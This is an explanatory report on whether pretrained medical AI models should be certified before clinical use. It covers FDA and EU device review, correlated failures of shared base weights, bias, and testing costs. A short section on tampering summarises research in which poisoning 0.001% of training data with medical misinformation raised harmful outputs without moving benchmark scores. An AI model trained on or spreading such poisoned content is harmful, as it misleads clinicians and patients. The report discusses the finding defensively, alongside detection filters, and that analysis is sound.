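# Certifying pretrained medical AI models before clinical use: proposals, evidence and open questions

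## How pretrained weights reach patients and what regulators approve today

A pretrained medical AI model is a program that one organisation trains on a large collection of scans, patient records or medical text, and that others adapt into software for clinics. To certify such a model, an independent body would examine a named version and state that it meets written requirements, before anyone treats patients with a product built on it. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a scheme for medical use, and their regulators judge finished medical devices instead. China's medical products regulator issued a standard for pretrained models in medical devices in 2024. St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, found no counterpart in Europe or the United States.

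### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

Most current medical AI consists of neural networks, which process data through layers of simple arithmetic. A CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image) enters as a grid of numbers, one for the density of each small block of tissue. The network multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, to produce an output, such as the probability that the scan shows a tumour. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Together with the architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers), they determine what the model computes. Google's MedGemma 1.5 4B has about four billion weights, but *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) describes it as small enough to run offline.

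Training sets a model's weights, usually starting from random values. The developer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Earlier radiology models needed examples labelled by doctors. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that radiologists would circle each instance of pneumonia in the images. Doctors can label thousands of images this way but not millions, so developers pretrain on mostly unlabelled data. One common method is to hide part of a scan and train the network to fill it in. A large model pretrained this way that can serve many different tasks is called a foundation model.

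Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller, narrower set of examples. A company might download ResNet-50, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and retrain only the last layers to sort medical images, or it might let the new training change every weight. Either way, the resulting set of weights differs from the one it downloaded. Developers are drawn to fine-tuning because it is fast. Kottler estimates that a traditional single-purpose model might take six months of data cleaning, labelling and training, while a team can build new versions of a foundation model in weeks. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and steer a model with carefully written instructions. According to Google's developer guide, *MedGemma*, this requires the same validation as any other adaptation.

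The way a developer supplies a model affects who can change it. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and their copy changes only if they change it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers send in a scan and receive an output, and the developer can replace the model behind the connection. Microsoft offers both kinds. Its open MedImageInsight model for medical images has a paid, closed-weight counterpart, which it advertises as having "a continuously refreshed training checkpoint", meaning that the weights change over time. Open weights do not imply open training data, so a device maker may have all of a model's weights and still know very little about the patients whose scans were used to train it.

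### An illustrative case: the chest-CT model

Suppose that a university trains a model on several hundred thousand chest CT scans and posts the weights online with a short description and a licence. The case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. Four organisations download the file:

- Company A fine-tunes it to mark lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers.
- Company B fine-tunes it to detect probable pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lung) and move those scans to the top of the radiologist's queue.
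- Company C fine-tunes it to estimate a patient's chance of developing lung cancer within five years.
- A hospital fine-tunes it to draft the findings in its own radiologists' reports, for its own patients only.

All four use the university's file as their base model. None has to tell the university what it is doing, and the university may never learn that any of them exists.

Google's MedGemma is a real example of pretrained medical weights reaching outside developers. Google's earlier tool for CT scans was available only through its servers, but MedGemma 1.5, released in January 2026, accepts CT scans and is free to download and use commercially. Golden and Mahvar report millions of downloads for the MedGemma collection and hundreds of variants published by outside developers. They also report that the new version classified disease-related CT findings with 61% accuracy on an internal test,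 compared with 58% for the previous version, and they expect developers to improve on that by fine-tuning on their own data. Some tools built on MedGemma are already close to patient care. In Malaysia, the company Qmed Asia has used it to build a conversational guide to the country's clinical practice guidelines, and the health ministry describes the guide as practical for day-to-day decision support.

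### What the regulator approves

In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software counts as a device if its makers intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, subject to some exclusions such as purely administrative tools. Everything therefore starts from the intended use: the medical purpose for which the responsible company offers the product. The FDA infers this from labels and advertising, but also from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. It then places the device in one of three risk classes, from I (lowest) to III (highest). Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. For the rest, the agency set out the routes to market in the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for its advisers:

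- **510(k) notification**, for low- to moderate-risk devices with a "predicate", a comparable device already legally on the market. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to the predicate.
- **De Novo classification**, for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.
- **Premarket approval**, for high-risk devices.

Companies A and B would probably find predicates, since software that flags findings on CT scans is already on sale. The imaging company Aidoc obtained 510(k) clearance for a rib-fracture tool built on its own foundation model by citing an older version of the same tool. Company C might have to use De Novo if nobody has yet marketed a comparable risk estimate. Each company would have to apply separately. Clearance for Company A's nodule detector would not permit Company B to sell its own product, even though both were built from the same file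 of pretrained weights.

European law works in a similar way but through different institutions. The manufacturer states the device's intended purpose and determines its risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III). For any class above I, it must then engage a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess medical devices before sale. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation and issues a certificate, after which the manufacturer may apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU. Ada Health's symptom checker entered the European market as a class IIa device. St John Lynch and colleagues point out that it uses specialist medical knowledge and in-house reasoning algorithms rather than a general-purpose language model, so its approval is no guide to how a symptom checker built differently would be assessed.

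On both sides of the Atlantic, the regulator judges the device and does not separately judge the model inside it. The FDA explained in its 2024 briefing paper that foundation models can do many things and generally have no specific medical purpose, so they do not meet the definition of a device, although a product that a company builds on one for a stated medical purpose may well meet it. The same reasoning applies to the university's chest-CT weights. No American regulator has rejected them, because the university does not need to submit an application for them.

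### Who owes what to whom

The device maker bears almost all the duties in this chain. It has to show that its product is safe and effective, including any components it did not write. The FDA's long-standing position on off-the-shelf software is that a manufacturer who uses it "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for how the device performs. The medical software standard IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for components that were not developed for the device in question. A downloaded model fits that description, but only 34% of respondents classed it as SOUP when St John Lynch and colleagues surveyed 44 people at a medical device security conference in Boston in October 2025. Thirty per cent said that they used pretrained models in device development, and 9% did not know whether they did. The survey was a five-question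 quiz of one small audience, and the researchers offer it only as an early indication.

Device makers also have trouble getting the information they need to carry this responsibility. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that they may struggle to learn a foundation model's architecture, training method or training data, and medical device law gives them no general right to demand these from the developer. The law also doesn't require our university to warn Company A about a flaw it discovers later, or to keep a list of who downloaded the file. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, has urged the FDA to leave this unchanged and to exempt outside developers of foundation models from its quality-system rules. European AI law does place some duties on model developers. St John Lynch and colleagues conclude that a device maker should test for the worst case when a supplier tells it too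 little.

Developers reinforce this arrangement with notices. Microsoft says on its catalogue page that its medical imaging models are "not designed or intended to be deployed in clinical settings as-is", that nobody has established how well they perform in diagnosis or treatment, and that users alone must obtain any clearances. The closed-weight models it sells carry the same warning, according to Microsoft's *Health and Life Sciences AI Frontiers*. Google tells developers that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade". Google DeepMind lists support for triage and clinical decisions among the model's possible uses on its product page, but says in a footnote that the outputs are not meant to inform diagnosis or treatment directly. The two statements are just about compatible if the first describes what a developer could build and the second describes the model as supplied.

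These notices disclose missing evidence, but they also help protect developers from regulation. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, so a developer that disclaims any clinical purpose has a good argument that device law does not apply to it. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), the contract that covers MedGemma, is unusually open about this. Users may build medical products and must seek regulatory authorisation where it applies, but they may not use the models in any way that could lead a health regulator to deem Google the "manufacturer" of a device. If Google reasonably concludes that a regulator may do so, it can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and everything derived from it. A company with a MedGemma-based product running in hospitals would have to withdraw it. Google supplies the models "as is",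 disclaims liability as far as the law allows, and requires users to cover its costs if their use of a model injures someone. It may also update the models and does not promise to announce the updates.

Hospitals that buy AI software can test it on their own patients first. Akshay Chaudhari, a radiology researcher at Stanford, told MedTech Dive that a hospital usually collects about 1,000 of its own images with known answers and sees which vendor scores best. He called this method rudimentary and said that many hospitals without a data science team simply deploy the software. The hospital in the chest-CT case builds its own tool and sells nothing, so it does not trigger the usual regulatory review before sale. It may well be that no outsider will examine its fine-tuned weights before a radiologist relies on them. The EU has separate conditions for devices that hospitals make for their own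 use, while in the United States the FDA has concentrated on products that companies put on the market.

### Documentation, certification, authorisation and accreditation

People in this field use several words for approval rather loosely, though they mean different things. Documentation is the developer's own account of a model, such as the description the university posts with its weights, and nobody else need have checked it. In certification, an independent body compares a named version of the product with stated requirements and declares that it meets them. Authorisation is a regulator's legal permission to market a device for an intended use, and Companies A, B and C each need their own. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent to do its work, and does not cover any particular model. Europe combines certification with authorisation, since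 the law requires a notified body's certificate before most devices can be sold. Like an authorisation, that certificate belongs to the manufacturer of a device.

The university's weights currently have only documentation. A high rank on a public leaderboard would not change that. St John Lynch and colleagues treat these rankings as a rough guide at best, because a score reflects one set of test data at one moment, and developers can inflate it by testing repeatedly on the same cases.

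### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has begun to ask whether the current arrangement is enough. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use models to produce new text, images or other content. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, on risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards, AI systems that carry out multistep tasks, and a voluntary confidential file in which model developers could describe their models to the agency. The FDA proposes to keep judging the device, evaluating the final product "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from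 RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The paper has no legal force. The agency's web page for it describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes and that some of those for monitoring afterwards may not. The law firm Covington & Burling, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), estimates that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019, preceded the key guidance by several years.

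## Why shared weights might need their own check, and the case against

The FDA's plan to keep judging the finished product is one answer to the question of whether a regulator should examine a foundation model itself before anyone builds on it. Policy researchers took up that question some years earlier. Two research institutes looked to the FDA for lessons, though neither was writing specifically about medicine, and they disagreed about the base model.

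*Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and a study of how the FDA regulates the highest-risk medical devices. It concludes that models like GPT-4 are at least as complex and novel as those devices, and that a single failure could spread through everything built on them. It recommends compulsory approval before release, with a second approval for high-risk applications. But it warns that the FDA's methods may miss the risks of a general-purpose model, because the FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow purpose. It adds that high compliance costs could favour large companies, and that a regulator short of expertise might depend too much on the industry it oversees.

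Eight months later, the AI Now Institute was more doubtful in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It thought FDA-style review worked best for a specific application, where an examiner can test whether the product does its job. For the base model, it foresaw "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying every possible harm in advance. At a minimum, it wanted compulsory documentation of base models and their training data.

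A model pretrained only on chest CT scans has fewer possible uses than GPT-4, and an examiner could guess most of them. The AI Now objection is therefore weaker in medicine, and the case for a separate check depends more on four practical arguments.

### A defect in one base model can reach every product

Suppose the university in the chest-CT case had few scans from one manufacturer's machines, and its model reads those scans badly. The nodule detector, the clot detector, the cancer risk score and the hospital's report-drafting tool could all inherit the weakness. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, warn that weaknesses can spread this way.

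Suppose that each base model has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of carrying a serious hidden defect, and that every product built on a defective model inherits the defect. The table compares four organisations that start from four unrelated base models with four that all start from the university's.

| | Four unrelated base models | One shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defective products | 0.4 | 0.4 |
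| Chance that at least one is defective | 34% | 10% |
| Chance that all four are defective | 0.01% | 10% |
| Base models an examiner must check | 4 | 1 |

Sharing weights replaces frequent small failures with rarer, larger ones, without making the average product worse. It also lets an examiner protect four products by checking one model.

Sharing weights also weakens double-checking. Suppose that Company D builds a rival nodule detector on the same weights, and a hospital runs both. Each misses 10% of nodules. Both would miss the same nodule 1% of the time if their misses were independent, but 8.2% of the time if the misses had a correlation of 0.8, so the second detector would catch few of the nodules that the first missed. (The formula is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the miss rate and ρ the correlation.)

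Real correlations can be this high. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used each of 11 publicly available pretrained models to outline structures in medical images, such as polyps, brain tumours and a chamber of the heart. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a small final layer, four times for each model. They then measured how the accuracy of these versions correlated from case to case. Across five tasks, the average correlation was 0.87 to 0.96 between versions that shared a base model or came from two closely related ones, and 0.23 to 0.68 between the other pairs.

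Two models may fail together because a case is hard. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much one expects independent models to agree. Choi and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty, which they measured by how well a separate group of models did on each case, and the gap persisted however they divided the models. However, their results do not show that using different base models solves the problem. By their measure, four models built on four different base models were worth only about 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that language models make correlated errors, especially when the models come from the same company.

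This evidence is limited in two ways. First, Choi and colleagues compared models doing the same task, whereas Companies A, B and C do different ones. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) did compare models across tasks, but its results were mixed and depended on how the shared model was adapted. Second, in the tasks where Choi and colleagues tried fine-tuning, it narrowed the gap between models with a shared base and the rest, but it did not reliably make a group of models more independent.

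The best evidence of actual defects in medical base models comes from pathology, where models examine images of stained tissue. Medical centres differ in their stains and scanners, and a model can learn to recognise the centre as well as the disease. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types. They classified each patch by the cancer type of the patches that the model represented as most similar. When the classification was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading patches came from. If the centre made no difference, one in five would have come from the same centre as the patch being classified. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading patches did.

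An examiner can detect this weakness before anyone builds a product. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) scored 20 models on whether they represented tissue with the same biology from different centres as more similar than tissue with different biology from the same centre. Every model failed on some samples, with the share ranging from 9% to 99% on the main test set. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on data in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, to encourage the classifiers to use the centre as a shortcut. The base model's score predicted how much accuracy the classifier lost, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93, falling to 0.64 to 0.85 for centres absent from the training data. The method finds only the kinds of confusion that the examiner thinks to label, but it is the clearest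 demonstration that testing a base model can reveal something useful about the models built on it.

Other defects affect some groups of patients more than others. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, on datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. It detected several conditions about as well as radiologists, but it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'. In the Spanish data, the miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The team tested the model as supplied, so these figures do not show how much of the bias would remain in a fine-tuned device. In *Foundation models for radiology*, de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues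 (2025) cite another study in which fine-tuning on balanced data removed only part of such biases.

Device makers can sometimes repair defects in the base models they build on. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), researchers trained seven pathology models to give matching results for the same tissue under different stains and scanners, using added weights that amounted to under 5% of the base model's size. All seven improved by between 0.05 and 0.37 on a 0-to-1 index of robustness to differences between centres. Most ended near 0.9, though the confidence scores of several became less reliable. A device maker can therefore stop a defect from reaching patients, but has to know about it first, and it would cost less for the developer to fix it once than for each device maker to fix it separately.

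### Testing once instead of many times

Companies A, B and C and the hospital all need to know how well the university's model works with different scanners, radiation doses and patient groups. Today each has to test this itself. A certifier could run the common tests once and share the results.

Whether this saves money depends on how many results remain valid after fine-tuning. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the common tests cost $200,000. Four organisations testing separately would spend $800,000. A certifier would spend $200,000 on the tests and $100,000 on running the scheme. If every result carries over to every product, the scheme saves $500,000. If only half carry over, each organisation spends $100,000 repeating the rest, and the saving falls to $100,000. If only a quarter carry over, the scheme costs $100,000 more than separate testing.

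In general, a scheme pays for itself when N > (C + F)/(rC), where N is the number of products, C the cost of the common tests, F the cost of running the scheme and r the share of results that carry over. With the figures above and r at a quarter, the scheme needs more than six products. Google reports hundreds of published variants of MedGemma, so even a low r might be enough there if a fair number of them become medical devices, but a university model with four users is a much weaker candidate.

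The pathology repair work suggests that r could be low. Fewer than 200 rounds of training improved Phikon-v2's robustness index from 0.47 to 0.84, so a test result for the original weights would have been badly out of date after very light fine-tuning. De Almeida and colleagues describe a change in the other direction, "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model fine-tuned on a small dataset gets worse at things it used to do well. The argument from cost is therefore strongest for products that leave the base weights unchanged.

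### Training data that device makers cannot see

If Company A's detector keeps missing nodules in young women, the cause may be the university's training data. Perhaps it contained few young women, or their scans came mostly from one hospital with an old machine. Company A can measure the failure without seeing the data, but may struggle to explain it or predict where else it will occur. A certifier could inspect the data in confidence and report anything relevant.

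Undisclosed training data can also make test results unreliable. Grisi and colleagues found that one model, Midnight-12k, ranked seventh of 20 on their main test set but first on two others. Its developer had trained it only on a public cancer archive that also supplied one of those two sets, and the researchers think this overlap may partly explain its success there. They could investigate the overlap because the developer had disclosed the source. A device maker using a model with undisclosed training data cannot be sure that its own test images were not used to train the model.

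However, access to the data may reveal less than one would hope. In *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) surveyed large medical imaging datasets containing 74 million images. Most came from richer countries, and Africa had no large collection. The three biggest datasets hold about nine-tenths of the images. Only one of them records patients' ages and none records sex or race, so an inspector with every file still could not count the young women. Access to the data is also not always necessary for finding a bias. Yang and colleagues needed only the weights and labelled test images to show that CheXzero encoded patients' sex, age and race, which they suggest may help explain its uneven errors.

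So the argument supports better documentation more clearly than it supports certification. A developer could give device makers a breakdown of the patients, hospitals and scanners in its data without a certifier. A certifier is useful when the developer won't disclose these details publicly, or when someone needs to check that they are accurate.

### Tampering before download

Someone might corrupt a model before a device maker downloads it, either by slipping false material into its training data or by altering the finished weights. The best-known medical evidence concerns training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text that included deliberate medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when false text made up 0.001% of the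 training data in this study, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

This result shows that the danger is real, but it is also a problem for certification proposals, because a certifier who relied on standard benchmarks would have passed the corrupted models. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* makes the same point about tampered models generally, and adds that training sets are too large for experts to screen in full. Digital signatures can show whether a file has changed since its release, but not whether its training data was sound.

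A useful check would therefore have to cover where the data came from and who could change it. A device maker cannot do this from outside, so the case for an upstream examiner is fairly strong here. The alternative is to screen the model's answers. Alber and colleagues built a filter that compares them with a database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. A device maker could add such a filter without anyone certifying the base model.

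### The AI for Health Imaging network

Some specialists in medical imaging have called for certification. The AI for Health Imaging network links five large EU-funded projects that develop and test AI for medical scans. De Almeida and colleagues, writing on the network's behalf, conclude that researchers and clinicians "should strive to certify that foundation models are transparent, clinically relevant, and broadly applicable". They do not say who should issue the certificates or what a model would have to achieve to earn one.

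In more detail, they propose that hospitals continually test and retrain models, each using its own patients' data. They point to a Swedish project that tests several developers' models on data from multiple institutions, and to a German network in which hospitals with less computing power concentrate on testing. This would suit a certificate that could change from month to month with hospitals' results, but not one that a body issues once and leaves alone.

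The network also believes that foundation models are less biased and generalise better than older models trained from scratch on labelled images. If a strict certification scheme made good base models scarce or expensive, some device makers might go back to training on a few thousand labelled scans, and patients could get worse products.

### False confidence

A hospital manager who sees "certified for medical use" on a set of weights may think the product built on them has been certified. Device makers could make a similar mistake and test less. The term would be easy to misread because a base model has no intended use of its own to judge. The Boston survey suggested some confusion about how to classify a downloaded model.

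A pass mark would also hide differences that matter. In tests by Grisi and colleagues, the models Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median score, but the share of samples in which biology did not outweigh the centre was 13% for one and 23% for the other. Supporters of certification can reply that a certificate could list the version, the tests, the results for each group of patients and the known weaknesses. That would help a device maker's engineers, who have reason to read it, more than a hospital that sees only the word "certified" in a sales brochure.

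### Costs and open releases

The cost of an assessment depends little on the developer's size. An assessment at the invented price of $300,000 used above would add 1% to the cost of a $30 million project and 60% to that of a $500,000 university project. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and help in meeting them. Lighter requirements are harder to defend in medicine, because a missed tumour does the same harm no matter who trained the model.

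The device makers who save on testing could pay instead. Each would prefer to let another company pay first and then use the results, so they would need to agree on how to split the bill. If they did, small device makers might be among the main winners, even though certification could hurt small developers, because they would get test results they could never have afforded alone.

Universities might respond by not releasing their models. The university in the chest-CT case earns nothing from Companies A, B and C. If releasing the weights meant paying for an assessment, opening its patient data to inspectors and answering questions for years, it could publish a paper and keep the weights private. Commercial developers are wary too, as Google's licence terms for MedGemma show.

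Fewer open releases would mean fewer people looking for defects, as well as the loss of cheaper products. The pathology studies and the work on shared failures all relied on models that outsiders could obtain and examine. A voluntary scheme avoids most of this problem, but it would probably attract the developers with the most money and the fewest weaknesses to hide. A compromise would be to leave release unrestricted and require certification only when a company puts the weights into a medical device. The university could then publish freely, though Company A would still need the university's cooperation to get the training data inspected.

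### Does device review already catch what matters?

There is a good argument for the FDA's approach. Hospitals use the finished device on patients, with its fine-tuned weights, software and warnings, so that is what a regulator should test. If Company A's detector fails on one manufacturer's scanners, a trial that includes those scanners will reveal the failure, whether the university or Company A introduced the fault. Regulators could catch many of the failures found in pathology and chest X-ray models, without certifying the weights, by requiring every maker to test across several hospitals, scanners and groups of patients.

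Checking each finished product would not catch every flaw in the shared weights. A company can only test on the patients and machines it has. If its test scans come from the same few hospitals as the training data, a model that has learned to recognise the hospital rather than the disease may still do very well. Corrupted training data may affect only a few topics that no reviewer thinks to ask about. A hospital's own report-drafting tool may get no outside review at all.

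Separate reviews also make a common cause hard to spot. If Companies A and B each report trouble with the same scanner, their reports may go to different reviewers, who may not know that the two products share a base model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* describes a similar risk inside hospitals, where departments that monitor their own AI tools can miss a weakness that all the tools share.

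A regulator could solve part of this problem without certifying anything, by requiring each device maker to name its base model and version and keeping a searchable list of them. Once Company A reported the fault, the regulator could warn Company B the same day. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar recommendation in 2023, that companies should tell users which foundation model their product runs on. However, the list would help only after the first failure was reported, whereas certification is meant to find the fault before any patient is scanned.

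## What a certificate on base weights can say about a device built from them

A certificate on the university's chest-CT weights would protect patients only if the certifier's findings still held for the products that companies build from those weights. The main technical objection is that the certifier cannot begin, because regulators assess whether a device is safe for its intended use and a base model has none.

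If the university's model represented spots smaller than 5 mm badly, the defect would be serious for Company A, whose product detects early lung cancers. It might hardly matter for Company B, whose product detects blood clots. Whether a certifier called the model safe or unsafe, the verdict could be wrong for one of the two products.

### The intended-use objection

European device law relies on the intended use at every step of risk management, as Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) explain in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. The manufacturer first states what the device is for, who will use it and on which patients, along with any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitors the device once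 it is on sale. Without an intended use, the manufacturer has no basis for its estimates, because nobody knows who will use the device or on whom.

Onitiu and colleagues call this "forward-walking" and argue that it fails for large language models even after a company has adapted one to a medical task. Their example is a tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with symptoms of lung cancer. The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's notes and types a question. One doctor asks for a report on suspected cancer. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers. It is then working as a general lung disease device, a use that nobody has assessed.

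Attempts to fix a fault can also cause trouble, by widening what the tool can do without removing the hazard. In the same example, human reviewers notice that the model invents symptoms, and the company trains it further on their feedback. The model improves on the errors they caught and gets slightly better at recognising empyema (pus around the lung), but it still invents symptoms for other patients.

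As a remedy, they propose working backward. The company would first explore what the model can do on a type of task, such as answering questions, then identify the users, hazards and trade-offs that follow, and only then decide on the intended use.

The lung-cancer tool is a thought experiment, and its lessons apply much more to the hospital's report-drafting tool than to Company A's nodule detector, which takes no typed questions and gives the same kind of answer for every scan. The argument gives reasons both against and for certification. If a company struggles to define the medical purpose of a model it has already fine-tuned, a certifier has little chance of defining it before fine-tuning. But a device maker who has to start from the model's capabilities needs to know what they are, which is why Onitiu and colleagues want developers further up the supply chain to provide more documentation.

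The FDA raised the same problem in its 2024 briefing paper, warning that when a generative model can do many things, it may be difficult to confirm the limits of a device's intended use, and therefore to assign the device to a risk class. The FDA plans to keep judging the finished product, which its 2026 discussion paper calls "the final user-facing device, as configured" (quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026, by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review). Besides the base weights, a device's configuration includes the fine-tuning, the instructions that the company adds to each request, the filters on the output, and the score at which the software raises an alarm, and a change to any of these can affect what happens to a patient.

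This is a convincing argument against certifying any base model as safe for medical use, but it is much less convincing against certificates with more limited claims.

### Which findings carry over

A finding about the base model carries over to a device if nothing the device maker does can make it false. Only some of the findings a certifier might want to state about the university's weights meet this condition.

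| Finding about the university's weights | Does it hold for the finished device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining scans came from these hospitals and scanners | Yes | Later training cannot change where earlier data came from |
| Company A started from this exact file | Yes | It is a fact about the past, though Company A must keep records to prove it |
| The model copes well with different scanners | Perhaps | Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken this |
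| The model works about as well for women as for men | Perhaps | The device maker's own data may favour one group |
| The model finds 95% of lung nodules | No | This depends on the device's training, alarm setting and patients |

A certificate can record facts about the base model's training that stay true however much Company A alters the weights, such as that the university trained it on scans from nine hospitals. A certifier might also correctly report that the university never trained on a certain public test set. But Company A could then fine-tune on that set, which would make its model's score on the set worthless. Only Company A can vouch for what it added to the base model.

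**Robustness and fairness.** When a device maker keeps the base weights unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top, the base model's weaknesses tend to carry over to the device, as pathology tests by Grisi and colleagues showed. The effects of fine-tuning are less predictable. Additional training made seven pathology models more robust but made the confidence scores of several less reliable, so a certifier could not infer one property from the other.

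A review of medical imaging studies offers no support for a rule that a certificate stays valid as long as fine-tuning changes less than a set share of the base weights. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) covered 705 studies that adapted existing foundation models to medical images, 473 of which made controlled comparisons. It found no consistent ranking among freezing the base weights, training a small number of weights, retraining part of the model and retraining all of it. Results varied with the task, the data and the method of comparison. This evidence is indirect, because the comparisons measured how well adapted models performed, not how much of the original model's behaviour survived.

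The review also shows that researchers rarely collect the evidence a certifier would need. Only 173 of the 705 studies (24.5%) had confirmed tests on independent outside data, and only 10 (1.4%) reported on calibration or uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk develop the disease. Company C's whole product is a probability of this kind, and the company can learn very little from the research about whether fine-tuning would preserve the base model's calibration.

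Compression can matter too, although it involves no new data. A company may round each weight to fewer digits so that the model fits on a hospital's own computer. In an invented example, Company A's detector catches 900 of 1,000 nodules before rounding. Afterward it misses 20 that it used to catch and catches 18 that it used to miss, so its sensitivity, the share of real nodules it finds, falls only from 90% to 89.8%. But if 100 of the nodules belong to younger women, the detector used to catch 90 of those, and all 20 losses and none of the gains fall in this group, its sensitivity for younger women drops to 70%. A certifier who permits compression should therefore ask for new results for each group as well as the average.

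A language model can behave differently even when its weights stay the same. Onitiu and colleagues point out that a model may change its answer when a doctor rephrases a question, and they cite work in which prompts with too little information made models invent more. A device maker could therefore use the certified weights but write instructions that produce behaviour the certifier never saw. Those instructions also affect safety behaviour, such as declining questions outside the device's scope or admitting uncertainty. A certifier can test this behaviour under one set of instructions, but the device maker has to test it again under its own. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering tests that repeat and rephrase prompts and try to push a device out of its scope.

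The device maker has to show **performance on a named disease** for each new device. If the university trained its model to fill in hidden parts of scans, the model can't flag nodules until Company A trains it to. Even with every weight fixed, sensitivity depends on the threshold the company sets for an alert. For example, a2z-Unified-Triage is a product that flags urgent findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The table gives its results for acute pancreatitis at two thresholds, taken from the clearance record reproduced in Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*. The last two columns apply these results to 1,000 patients, of whom 10 are assumed to have the disease.

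| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity (share of scans without the disease correctly left unflagged) | Missed cases per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 98.0% | 87.8% | 0.2 | 121 |
| High specificity | 92.9% | 99.8% | 0.7 | 2 |

Whether a hospital accepts the false alarms may depend on how many radiologists it has and how busy it is, so the developer of a base model cannot make that choice for the hospital.

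### How Aidoc and a2z narrowed the task

Companies have taken products of this kind through FDA review without anyone having to decide whether a foundation model is safe in general. They requested permission for a short list of uses and tested the products for those uses.

Aidoc began with a single finding, rib fracture. To build that tool, which the FDA cleared in early 2025, it retrained an existing product and added a pretraining stage using its foundation model, CARE1. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* reports that the company later won clearance for 11 more findings on CT scans, bringing the total in one workflow to 14. Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% across the 11. In a letter, the FDA classifies the product line, BriefCase-Triage, as class II triage and notification software, which moves suspicious scans up the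 queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient whose finding the software misses loses only the benefit of an earlier reading.

The a2z product (FDA number K252366), cleared in November 2025, falls under the same regulation and covers seven findings, including pancreatitis, bowel obstruction and unruptured aortic aneurysm. The company tested it on 675 scans from 643 patients at 12 sites in five US states. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and a third settled disagreements. The product met the FDA's criteria, which were sensitivity and specificity above 80% for two of the findings and an AUC above 0.95 for the other five. (The AUC is the probability that the software scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random scan without it.)

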